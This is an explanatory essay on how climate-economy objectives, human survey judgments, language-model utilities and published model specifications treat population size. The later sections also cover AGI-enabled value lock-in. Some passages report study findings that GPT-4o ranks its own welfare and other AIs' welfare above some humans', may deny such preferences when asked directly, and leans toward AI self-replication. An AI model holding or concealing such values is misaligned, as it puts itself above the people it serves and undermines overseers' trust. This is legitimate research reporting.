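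Less intuitively, more people led to a lower optimal peak temperature under both objectives, and the effect was stronger under DICE's. A higher carbon price makes the world stop emitting carbon dioxide sooner, so warming peaks earlier and at a lower level. Under DICE's objective, emissions ended more than half a century earlier in the high projection than in the low one. In the Ultralow scenario, it was never optimal to eliminate emissions completely. Gaffin and O'Neill had found in 1997 that more people meant a higher optimal peak, but their version of DICE contained an error that made complete decarbonization too expensive.

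In a version with separate regions, the optimal price for 2025 was about $30 a ton with the medium projection and $24 with the low one. Sub-Saharan Africa accounted for the largest part of the difference. Lower population growth there alone reduced the price by 11%.

The carbon-price contrast between 85% and 5% shows the effect of giving larger generations more weight, which is not quite the contrast between the total and average views as philosophers usually define them. Suppose one generation has 5 billion members and the next has 10 billion. Adding up period averages gives both generations equal weight, so each member of the larger one counts half as much. An average over all the people in both generations would count everyone equally and, for a fixed population path, would select the same policy as the total view. The supplement acknowledges this equivalence for a discounted version of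 the average.

### Which population the objective prefers

Scovronick and colleagues also compared the population paths by scoring each under its own optimal climate policy. The table shows each score as a percentage of the medium path's score.

| Objective | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted total | 192.3 | 100 | 40.4 |
| Sum of period averages | 99.5 | 100 | 100.6 |

Many researchers recommend slower population growth to limit climate change, and it does make a temperature target cheaper to reach. With DICE's objective and a limit of 2 °C, moving from the medium population path to the low one saves about $30 billion in 2020 and $157 billion in 2050. The paper compares this with funding gaps of about $5 billion a year for contraception and $40 billion for schooling in poorer countries. Yet the same objective ranks the low path as much worse, because it counts the missing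 lives as a loss that far exceeds the savings. An average objective favors the low path, but only by 0.6%.

The scores in the first row also depend on the zero. The supplement reports total utility for several critical levels, and its figures are enough to work out the result without any constants.

| Zero placed at | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| $730 a year | **25,763** | 17,894 | 12,719 |
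| $3,775 (DICE) | **6,262** | 3,257 | 1,315 |
| $10,000 | **−63** | −1,491 | −2,384 |
| No constants | about −11,560 | about −10,120 | **about −9,110** |

The high and low paths tie when the zero is at $43,915, roughly the income per person in the United Kingdom at the time. Dropping the constants has the same effect as placing the zero above any possible income, so it reverses the ranking. With the zero at $10,000, the high path still beats the others, but all three score below an empty world. Scovronick and colleagues consider this level too high, because it implies that adding people with the average income of Morocco or Ukraine makes the world worse.

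### The Stern Review's discount rate

The British government's 2006 *Stern Review* used the same kind of objective as DICE but recommended much faster action. It discounted welfare at only 0.1% a year, compared with 1.5% in DICE at the time of Scovronick and colleagues' study. *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2017) explains that the 0.1% reflected only the risk of human extinction.

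At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving the next century. If Nordhaus's 1.5% were also an annual risk of extinction, the chance would be about 23%. He and Barrage instead choose the rate together with η so that the model matches observed interest rates and returns on capital, and in 2023 they lowered it to 1%.

The Review's conclusion depended on its η of 1.01 as well as its low rate of time preference. A lower η gives less priority to poorer generations, which in these models are the earlier ones. The discount rate on money is roughly the rate of time preference plus η times the growth rate of consumption. If consumption grows by 2% a year, that gives about 2.1% with the Review's parameters and 4.4% with those of the 2013 DICE model. Preventing $1,000 of damage a century from now is then worth about $120 today in the first case, but only $13 in the second. Scovronick and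 colleagues found that lowering time preference to 0.1% while leaving η at 1.45 didn't raise near-term carbon prices to the Review's level, even with the high population path.

### When climate policy can prevent extinction

The Review fixes the annual risk of extinction at 0.1%, so cutting emissions can't reduce it. Méjean and colleagues built a model in which the risk starts at 0.1% and rises with each degree of warming above 1 °C. Climate policy in their model therefore affects how many people will ever live, even though the size of each generation is still an input.

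Their objective multiplies average welfare by N^β, where N is the number of people who live before extinction. Like the exponent v in the settlement example, β runs from 0 for the average view to 1 for the total view. They discount only for the risk of extinction. They compared business as usual with emission paths that limit warming to 3 °C or 2 °C. The table gives the preferred path when η, which they call inequality aversion, is 3.

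| Extra annual risk of extinction per degree | Average view | Total view |
|---|---|---|
| None | business as usual | business as usual |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | business as usual | 2 °C |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 °C | 2 °C |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 °C | 2 °C |

In the second row, three degrees of warming adds only 2 in a million to an annual extinction risk of 1 in 1,000. That is enough to change the best choice under the total view from no climate policy to the strictest one, because all the lives that an early extinction would prevent count towards the total. A longer future adds less value under the average view, but it still adds some because later generations in the model are richer and raise the average.

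The population view makes no difference in the top and bottom rows. When policy can't affect extinction, the same costs and damages count under both views, and when the added risk is large enough, both lead to the 2 °C path.

The best policy also depends on inequality aversion (η). If policy doesn't affect extinction, the best option under both views is 2 °C when η is 1, 3 °C when it is 2, and business as usual when it is 3. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2023), in *Unexpected ethical consensus for averting catastrophic climate change*, describe the controversial reasoning behind this pattern, that reducing inequality means letting later generations pay if progress will make them richer.

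A risk of extinction can reverse the pattern. With β at 0.1 and an added risk of 3 in a million per degree, the preferred limit rises from 2 °C to 3 °C as inequality aversion increases, then returns to 2 °C. *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2020) attributes such reversals to two opposing effects. Higher inequality aversion reduces the welfare gain from preventing extinction, but also reduces the welfare loss when people alive now consume less. People with opposite views on inequality could therefore agree on a strict climate policy.

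The number of years a model covers also matters. With an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, Méjean and colleagues had to include 10,000 years, because stopping earlier could wrongly favor business as usual. A standard run of DICE covers 500 years. Stopping there makes little difference when the model discounts at 1% or more, but a designer who lowered the discount rate without extending the time horizon would still ignore most future people.

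Little evidence supports any of these extinction rates, and the model compares only three policies. It still shows why the population view can matter far more for catastrophic risks than for ordinary climate damage.

Méjean and colleagues report that business as usual becomes the preferred policy again if each degree of warming adds more than 50 percentage points to the annual risk of extinction, because future people are then unlikely to exist whatever anyone does. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) makes the related argument that acknowledging the risk of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it.

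### Models in which births and deaths respond

Lupi and Marsiglio (2021) make population part of their model. People choose how many children to have, and higher temperatures increase mortality. Accounting for these changes substantially raises the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more ton. They also examine capping population growth as an alternative to ordinary emission cuts.

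Gerlagh, Lupi and Galeotti (2022), in *Fertility and climate change*, model parents who trade off the number of children against what they can invest in each. The world's population peaks at 14.6 billion if governments only put a price on carbon. In the social optimum, which also requires family planning programs, it peaks at 11.6 billion. Because the two peaks differ by 3 billion people, the value that the objective assigns to an additional life no longer cancels out when the policies are compared.

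The answer also depends on what else the model includes. Gerlagh (2021) weighed the emissions from an extra child against the knowledge that a larger population creates. In most cases, the child was a net benefit to other families' average welfare, with a median value of about €22,000. This calculation leaves out the child's own welfare. A total-welfare objective would include it, so a child who slightly lowered other people's welfare could still raise the total.

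Recent work has also questioned whether population decline would help the climate much. Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues (2025), in *Is Less Really More?*, compare how a shrinking population and a stable one would affect temperatures and average income. Kuruc (2026), in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated*, argues that the environmental benefits of depopulation are far smaller than commonly believed. If Kuruc is right, a designer has less reason to treat population decline as climate policy, and the choice between population paths depends more on their other effects and on how the objective values additional lives.

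### Damages and discounting

Many economists would look first at parts of these models other than population ethics. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) describes the discount rate as potentially decisive for conclusions about climate policy. Barrage and Nordhaus call damages the thorniest issue in climate economics. Their model assumes that 3 °C of warming reduces world output by about 3%, but they also test an estimate of 9%.

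Scovronick and colleagues argue that population can matter as much as the discount rate. When the objective multiplies utility by population, L(t), faster population growth works like a lower rate of time preference. They found that switching between the high and low population projections changed the optimal carbon price about as much as switching the rate of time preference between 0.1% and 1.5%, which covers most of the range that climate economists debate. Economists had rarely debated L(t), though they had argued about the rate of time preference for years.

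This reply supports paying attention to how the objective weights generations of different sizes, but it does not make the zero important for carbon prices. Designers can reasonably spend more time on damages and discounting if they want only a carbon price, but not if they want to know whether a population policy is worthwhile.

### AI agents trained on climate-economy objectives

Researchers at Salesforce and the Canadian institute Mila used a similar objective to train AI agents in RICE-N, a simulation they introduced in 2022. It builds on RICE, Nordhaus's regional version of DICE. Each region of the world is represented by a reinforcement-learning agent that negotiates climate agreements and decides how much to save and how far to cut emissions. An agent's reward is the utility of consumption per person in its region, multiplied by the region's population.

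The agents were thus trained on a discounted total view of their own regions' welfare. Training does not test what this view implies about population size, because each region's population follows a fixed path that the agents' actions cannot change. An agent can therefore learn to negotiate well regardless of whether the reward treats an extra person as a gain or a loss.

That would change if a developer reused such a reward for an agent that also controlled health spending or family planning. Suppose people in its region consume $2,000 a year. With DICE's 2016 utility formula, each additional person at that level would lower the agent's reward by about 0.40, so letting people die would increase it. With only the first of the two constants, each additional person would raise the reward by about 0.60.

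## Population views learned from human judgments and written into specifications

RICE-N's reward is a formula, so anyone can work out how it treats an extra person. A large language model has no such formula to inspect, but it can acquire a population view from the texts it learns from, from people's choices between possible answers, and from principles its developer writes down.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the government should pay people to have more children. If annotators prefer answers that treat extra happy lives as a benefit, training makes such answers more likely, even if no annotator has heard of the total view. If the developer writes guidelines instructing annotators to prefer answers that leave the matter to parents, training makes those answers more likely instead. Before any annotator sees an answer, the model has learned from what economists, novelists and campaigners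 have written about population.

### What people judge

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) ran nine online experiments with American participants and analyzed answers from 157 to 825 people in each. Most used a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss), with 0 as neutral.

In one experiment, participants considered a world of 1,000 people, each either extremely happy or extremely unhappy. On average, they thought about 72% had to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. When the researchers made both feelings mild and stated that they were equally intense, the average was about 62%. The most common answer in that version was 51%, so many participants weighed happiness and suffering equally, while others gave suffering much more weight.

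Participants gave suffering no extra weight when they judged adding a single person. They rated adding someone at +100 about as good as adding someone at −100 was bad, whether the person joined an empty world or 10 billion people with neutral lives. On average, then, they did not share Narveson's view that making happy people is morally neutral.

Neither the total nor the average view fits the other answers. Participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000 equally happy ones, although average happiness is the same in both groups. They also preferred 4,000 people at a happiness level of 60 to 6,000 people at 40, which gives the same total. Fewer than half noticed that the totals were equal, but the result was similar among those who answered all the questions about totals and averages correctly.

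Another experiment set the two views against each other. Participants compared 1,000 people at happiness level 100 with a larger, less happy population, after instructions either to follow their first reaction or to think hard. They answered on a scale from 1 (the 1,000 people are definitely better) to 7 (the larger population is definitely better), with 4 meaning that both are equally good.

| Larger population | Quick answers | Reflective answers |
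|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Participants accepted a small loss of average welfare for many more people, but when the average was 50, even a billion people was not enough for them to accept the loss. Reflection made their answers closer to the total view.

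Participants tended to prefer a world with 1,000 people at −100 and another 1,000 at −90 to a world with only the first 1,000. The extra people raise the average, but their lives are close to the worst imaginable. Yet when asked in general terms, participants said it was bad for such people to come into existence. About 35% of those who judged unhappy populations contradicted themselves in this way.

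### What a system fitted to these answers would learn

A system trained on such judgments would learn different views depending on which questions the developer asked. Suppose it has to evaluate creating a world with 600 people at +100 and 400 at −100. If it learned from judgments about adding single people and sums their scores, it would rate the world as worth creating, because happy people outnumber unhappy people by 200. If it learned from judgments about whole worlds, it would rate this one as worse than nothing, because only 60% of the people are happy and participants required 72%.

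Caviola and colleagues point out that people can hold both opinions without contradiction, because one is about a change and the other is about a final state. But a system that gives each world a single score has to drop one of the opinions or let the value of a new person depend on who else exists.

A developer could try to summarize the answers with nᵛ × w̄, the compromise between the average and total views. Participants were roughly indifferent on average between 1,000 people at 100 and 100,000 at 70. Setting the two scores equal gives 100ᵛ × 0.7 = 1, so v is about 0.08. With that value, the formula would select plan 2 for the settlement. It also matches the participants' ranking of 100,000 people at 90, 100,000 at 50 and a million at 50. But it ranks a billion people at 50 well above the original 1,000, and participants did not.

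No other positive v would fit all the answers either. The formula always ranks a larger population above a smaller one at the same positive welfare. Participants slightly preferred a billion happy people to 10 billion, even though the researchers told them to assume no overcrowding or shortage of resources. Their median ideal size for a happy civilization was 1.5 million. The formula therefore fails to fit people's answers about very large populations, where its accuracy might matter most if a powerful system used it.

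Participants also disagreed more than the apparent indifference suggests. In the comparison with 100,000 people at 70, their answers were spread about as widely as if they had picked points on the scale at random. A reward model fitted to everyone's choices would score the two populations as nearly equal, although many participants clearly preferred one or the other.

Working conditions could matter too. Annotators paid per answer have a reason to answer quickly, and in these experiments quick answers were closer to the average view.

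It is also unclear how far the survey's findings generalize. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical*, a commissioned review, Stijn Bruers had only weak confidence in the finding that people treat adding happy people and adding unhappy people symmetrically. He expects people's judgments to depend on which other populations are available to choose from. For example, they might count only the bad lives if doing so let them avoid a repugnant conclusion.

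### Utilities fitted to language models' answers

Researchers can put similar choices to a language model after training. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating Earth. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and told each model to reply only "A" or "B". They presented the options in both orders and usually asked each question ten times.

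They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their statistical model, an outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ², and the probability that the language model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the language model picks x about 84% of the time. Like reward models, these utilities lack a zero.

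The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cyclic, meaning that the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. Larger models also had more similar utilities, even across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training texts cause this similarity, but they didn't test this explanation. If they are right, models learn values as well as facts from their training texts.

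However consistent a model's answers are, Eckersley's point about the impossibility theorems still applies to them.

### How the models value numbers of lives

To measure how models trade lives against one another, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of the same good, such as lives in one country. They fitted the curve

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

to the answers for each good and compared the curves. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States, and one atheist's life was worth roughly ten Christians' lives. GPT-4o also ranked its own welfare above that of a middle-class American. If someone asks it directly, it may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

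The logarithm matters more for population ethics than these ratios, which attracted the attention. On this curve, unlike on the total view, an additional life is worth less the more lives there are (about a/N for N lives). Every tenfold increase adds the same amount, whether from 10 lives to 100 or from a billion to 10 billion. If a system used the curve as its objective for the whole population, it would rate a disaster that killed 9 billion of 10 billion people as no worse than an accident that killed nine people in a population of ten.

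Extinction has no finite score, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A programmer might fix this by using ln(N + 1) instead. The extinction of 10 billion people would then count as less than ten times as bad as the extinction of ten people.

The curve also affects choices under risk. A system that maximizes the expected value of ln(N) is indifferent between saving 1,000 people for certain and a gamble with equal chances of saving one person or a million. On the total view, the gamble is far better, because it saves about 500,000 people in expectation.

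The score also depends on how people are grouped. If b is zero, 100 people in one country score 4.6a, but 100 people split evenly among ten countries score 23a if a developer adds up a separate curve for each country.

These are extrapolations, since Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve only to the quantities they asked about and did not propose it as an objective. The exchange rates also do not test the repugnant conclusion. Testing it would require a choice between a few excellent lives and very many lives barely worth living, as in the settlement's plans 1 and 4.

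One of their tests did involve creating artificial minds. The researchers described outcomes in which an AI system reproduces, and scored each by how much it would spread and how similar the new systems would be to it. These scores correlated moderately with the models' utilities, in some cases above 50%. GPT-4o also ranked other AI systems' welfare above that of some humans. An objective learned from such answers might favor copying AI systems, although the researchers describe this part of their work as preliminary.

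### Money later and people later

Mazeika and colleagues also measured how models discount the future. They asked each model to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. They left out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve.

GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward after t years has weight 1 / (1 + kt). This kind of curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. In the long run, the weight falls much more slowly than it does under constant-rate discounting. With k at 0.03, welfare 500 years from now would have a weight of about 0.06, more than 100,000 times its weight at a constant 3% a year.

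Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models give considerable weight to future value. But they base this on choices about money within five years, which show little about how the models value people born centuries later.

Hyperbolic discounting would also make a system inconsistent over time. Suppose k is 1, and a health program can help 100 people this year or 150 next year. The system helps the 100, because the 150 are weighted by one half and count as 75. If the same choice is ten years away, the options score about 9.1 and 12.5, so the system plans to help the 150. But when the time comes, it helps the 100 instead.

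### Changes of wording and changes of task

If a model's answers depend on the phrasing of the question, a utility fitted to one phrasing is weak evidence of the model's population view. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether phrasing affected the utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels and the wording of the request, and placed the questions after long passages of code. The utilities remained highly correlated across these changes.

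These checks support the claim that the answers aren't just noise, but a high correlation is easier to get when the outcomes are very different. The answers can rank an asteroid strike below a new kayak in every version of a question and still differ between versions on which of two similar populations is better. The largest reversals in Caviola and colleagues' survey also came from changing the task, for example from a general question to a comparison of two specific worlds, and translation and typing errors don't change the task.

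The order of the options also affected some answers. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often chose "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format has no option for it. In support, they found that averaging over both orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split, made the utilities better at predicting other choices.

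But a 50–50 split could also mean that a model treats two populations as incomparable. To tell the difference, a researcher could improve one population slightly and ask again. The improvement should settle the choice if the model was indifferent, but the split could remain if the model treats the populations as incomparable, which a fitted utility can't represent.

The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and developers can change such preferences through further training. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6%. Another language model simulated six citizens for each question, using profiles from US census data.

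A developer could use the same method to give a model a population view. The assembly would then include only present-day Americans' opinions, as a language model simulates them.

### What published specifications say about who matters

Developers also write documents that set out how their models should behave. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way* reports that OpenAI meant the first version of its Model Spec, from 2024, to guide the people who rated its models' answers. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, including to produce synthetic training data and rank responses. A sentence in such a document can therefore affect a very large number of training examples.

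OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) opens with goals that name several groups. The goals are to meet the needs of users and developers, prevent serious harm to "users or others", and advance OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity".

The phrase "all of humanity" fits very different population views. If it means everyone alive now, plan 1 is best for the settlement. If it means everyone who will ever live, a model still has to decide whether to consider their total or average welfare, and whether humanity includes people who would exist only under some plans.

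Read literally, a rule against harm doesn't forbid failing to create a happy person, since that harms nobody. But many people would say that creating someone in torment harms that person. A model that applied the rule this way would count bad new lives but not good ones. Most participants in Caviola and colleagues' survey didn't make this distinction, so a model's lessons from raters could conflict with its lessons from the rule.

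Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* that Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models raises the possibility that Claude has "some kind of consciousness or moral status". If Claude does, the number of copies Anthropic runs could become a question of population ethics.

A model's learned views can also influence the document that later models learn from. Askell and Carlsmith, the constitution's main authors, acknowledge contributions from several Claude models.

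Writing down a principle doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Anthropic's *Claude’s constitution* (2026) warns that Claude might not always live up to its ideals because training is difficult. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) present tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. Tests like these can catch a model that breaks a stated rule, but if a principle allows several population views, a model can pass with any of them.

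### From answers to actions

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models' open-ended answers match their fitted utilities. They asked, for example, which painting from a Boston museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities carry over to a different format, but the models were only answering questions with no real consequences.

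People's judgments and their willingness to act can differ widely. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot study in which 14 people imagined being able to press a button that would cause one person a minute of intense pain and give ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure. All of them refused to press it, and all but one said that no number of people receiving pleasure would be enough.

Similarly, the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a survey in which people wanted about 100 happy people for every unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. That ratio is far higher than the roughly three to one that participants required when they judged whether a world of extremely happy and extremely unhappy people was better than nothing. The Center reports the survey result secondhand,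 and it campaigns for giving priority to suffering.

The difference matters for training because an optimizer uses judgments about which outcome is better to choose what to bring about. Someone who says in a survey that a miserable world would be better with another 1,000 people at −90 might still be horrified by a proposal to create them, and a system that learned only from the survey would not share that reluctance.

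A deployed system may also never face an explicit question about population. An AI agent that manages a health budget would choose among surgery, contraception and fertility treatment, perhaps using software that counts only existing patients when it scores each option. The agent might say in conversation that future people matter just as much as existing ones, but if it followed the software's scores, that opinion would not affect who is born.

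Researchers could test this by giving an agent a simulated health budget and varying only how many births each treatment leads to. They could compare its spending with its answers about the value of additional lives, and repeat the test with different software to see whether the agent or the software determines the result.

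## How a default could settle a civilization's population for good

A health service that discovers a bias against fertility treatment in its software can correct it the following year. For an unexamined objective to determine how many people ever live, three things have to happen:

1. An AI system, or an institution that relies on one, gains lasting influence over births, the creation of digital minds or the settlement of space.
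2. Its objective survives for as long as that influence does.
3. Nobody with the power to change the objective sees anything wrong with it.

Even if each were as likely as not, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have only a one-in-eight chance.

### Influence over births and digital minds

So far, AI systems affect births only indirectly, for example by helping to allocate a health budget. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any task at least as well as a person. Most new beings would then probably be AI systems, and their makers would choose the systems' preferences. If such systems have welfare, a company's rule about when to copy or delete them is a population policy.

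No single company or health service could settle a civilization's population while others followed different rules. But one institution might come to dominate the rest, or many might adopt the same objective, as the builders of the leading climate-economy models did.

### Early claims on space

Settling space would affect far more lives than any policy on Earth. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that a civilization from Earth could affect 20 billion galaxies. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to all of those galaxies and to every star system in the Milky Way. Each spacecraft could carry an AGI and robots to build an industrial base.

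Early claims matter most if star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer. The first owners could then keep them indefinitely, and anyone who wanted one later would have to trade for it. Under a "finders keepers" rule, the most powerful groups would get the most, and if governments held an auction, the richest would. Dividing the galaxies equally among everyone alive today would give each person about two and a half. Many owners would have no use for theirs, so AI systems serving their wishes might leave most galaxies empty without anyone objecting.

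A race within the solar system could decide who makes these claims. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical company that spends $500 million on solar collectors in space and uses their energy to build more. After four years of this growth, a rival would have to invest $40 billion to catch up.

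These are the author's rough estimates, and commenters disputed the scenario. One said that going from today's separate, underfunded projects to a self-replicating factory in deep space would be like going from a medieval blacksmith to a gigafactory. Another suspected that growth on Earth would produce a winner before anyone needed to go to space.

History also gives some reason to doubt that first owners would keep their claims. Castles and trenches once favored defenders, but attackers eventually found ways to overcome them. MacAskill replies that this pattern could end once a civilization has discovered nearly all possible technology. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he adds that it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the Outer Space Treaty, and that the United States takes a very permissive position on extracting them.

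### Preserving the objective

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI would make it possible to preserve almost any set of values for a very long time. They use "lock-in" to describe a situation where the long-run outcome was once notably uncertain but only a much smaller set of possibilities remains likely. They claim that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an AGI-based institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

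The argument starts with how an institution could store its objective. It can keep several copies and restore any damaged part by majority vote. If each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of corruption, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. Keeping the copies in different places also protects against local disasters.

A stored formula doesn't settle every later question. For example, an institution that promised to serve "humanity" might have to decide whether that includes uploaded minds. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole artificial minds that understand the original goal, then starting fresh copies for each hard case. To guard against gradual changes in its values, the institution could reset its AI systems often, test them in simulated crises, and have less experienced copies supervise more experienced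 ones.

They also note that past regimes ended or changed because of invasion, rebellion, the deaths of leaders or the spread of new technology. A dominant institution with loyal AI soldiers and officials could avoid most of these threats. But the evidence they cite on how much leaders' deaths matter is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when they wrote, indicates that eliminating aging would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years.

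Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storage and defence solid but are less sure that AI systems would keep the intended goals. They know of no credible objection to complete stability but can't rule out every way that goals might drift. Their paper is about what is feasible, not what people will choose to do.

In *Weak point in “most important century”* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky called his earlier discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden and colleagues fill in much of the missing detail, but they are reasoning about institutions that nobody has built.

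An institution could gain permanent control in stages. MacAskill describes leaders who secure power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. Their chance of keeping power forever depends on how quickly the risk of failure falls. If each renewal has a 5% chance of failing, they have about a 63% chance of completing nine renewals, which would keep them in power for more than 10,000 years, but they will almost certainly lose it eventually. If the risk starts at 5% and halves with each renewal, they have about a 90% chance of never losing power.

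### A mistake that hurts nobody alive

An AI system that served present preferences well might produce what Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond, and all are wonderfully happy. They can live almost as they like, war has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

The table compares one generation in this future with two much larger populations. Their size, 10²³, is Bostrom's estimate for the Virgo Supercluster. The ten billion people alive when the choice is made have welfare of 10 in every case.

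| Future | Existing people only | Total | Critical level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia: 10¹¹ people at 10 | 10¹¹ | 10¹² | 8 × 10¹¹ |
| 10²³ people at 10 | 10¹¹ | **10²⁴** | **8 × 10²³** |
| 10²³ people, nearly all at 1 | 10¹¹ | 10²³ | −10²³ |

On the total view, common-sense utopia has only a trillionth of the value of the second future. Many people would take this as a reason to reject the total view rather than the utopia.

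On the total view, the third future is also far better than common-sense utopia, but on the critical-level view it is worse than having no people at all. An institution that expanded to avoid a mistake on the first view could therefore make one on the second.

Short lives can have the same effect even if they are very happy. Suppose a person lives for 80 years with a lifetime welfare of 10, and the same resources could support 80 equally happy digital minds that run one after another for a year each. Total welfare is 10 either way. But each mind has a lifetime welfare of 0.125, so with a critical level of 2, the 80 minds score −150 and the person scores 8. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that if a longer life brings diminishing returns, the total view favors the short lives.

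The first column shows why a mistake could go unnoticed. Existing people are equally well off in all three futures, so none of them has a personal reason to object. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, notes that much past moral progress came from mistreated groups who protested, went on strike and built movements. People who never exist can't do any of these things. Digital minds with poor lives could complain, but their designers might make them content with those lives.

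The essay uses American family size to show how easily people can overlook such a loss. If the US fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the country's population would now be over a billion. On the total utilitarian view, smaller families have arguably caused an enormous loss of welfare, yet few people list them among the country's moral failures. The example can't show that the total view is right, and on a person-affecting view there was no loss.

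Some people alive today hold the total view and would notice if a civilization stayed small. The chain requires only that they lack the power to change the civilization's size.

### Sharing the future by trade

People who want a larger population may not need to persuade everyone. *Convergence and Compromise* describes a future in which most people want a common-sense utopia, while a minority of total utilitarians want to fill the universe with happy lives. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything they want, because the Milky Way is only one of 20 billion galaxies.

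Even a small minority might be able to get such a deal. If most people care mainly about nearby resources that they can use soon, total utilitarians could trade their share of those for distant galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to make such bargains easier to find and enforce.

They expect smaller gains when both sides want every galaxy and each has a very specific use for them. But a good compromise may still be possible between two views that disagree only about population size. In the earlier example, the settlement has $5 million a year, logarithmic utility and a zero level of $340. Everyone would live on about $920 a year under the total view, and on about $2,500 under a critical level of 1. The table shows how close each view's score comes to its highest possible value, as a share of that value.

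| Arrangement | Total view | Critical-level view |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on $920 | 100% | 0% |
| Everyone on $2,500 | 74% | 100% |
| Half the money spent each way | 87% | 50% |
| Everyone on about $1,520 | 91% | 82% |

Both sides do better with the intermediate standard of living than they would by splitting the money, because they agree about what makes a life good. If one side wanted only brief moments of bliss and the other wanted long lives full of achievement, a compromise might be worth little to either.

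Trade also requires someone with resources to care how many people will exist in the future. If a few people control everything, possibly none of them will. Even if power is widely spread, a majority could ban the settlement of other galaxies. Someone could also demand resources from total utilitarians by threatening to create millions of miserable minds. According to the essay, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value. Its claims about trade and threats rest on reasoning and analogies with present-day bargaining.

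### Present people who want growth

Aggregating present preferences wouldn't necessarily keep the population small. Even a small weight on total welfare can dominate the sum once very large populations are possible. People could also want growth for selfish reasons. *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that someone might value 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000.

The survey evidence on what people want points both ways, since Caviola and colleagues' participants preferred larger happy populations only up to a point.

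People also may not be willing to pay for population growth that doesn't benefit them. *Convergence and Compromise* estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the $800 billion that their wealth would earn at a 5% return. This is weak evidence that greater wealth won't by itself make people much more generous, although in theory very rich people should spend more on others as they run out of ways to benefit themselves. The estimate also doesn't measure how many people want a larger population.

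### Groups that expand

A civilization could also grow because people who want growth gradually outnumber everyone else. Suppose 1% of a population grows by 2% a year while the other 99% stays the same size. The growing group will match the rest in size after about 232 years. *Convergence and Compromise* makes a similar argument about people who care about the distant future, who may save more and have more children. It reasons from incentives, not from data on savings or births.

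Selection also takes time and requires later generations to keep the trait that makes a group grow. American families became much smaller over the past two centuries even though larger families leave more descendants, so inherited habits that increase growth don't always spread. Designers could make digital minds copy their predecessors' goals much more reliably, which would strengthen selection. But a dominant institution could prevent selection by controlling who may copy minds or leave for other stars.

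Even if groups that expand outcompete the rest, the result need not be good on the total view, because selection favors groups that grow whether or not their members have lives worth living.

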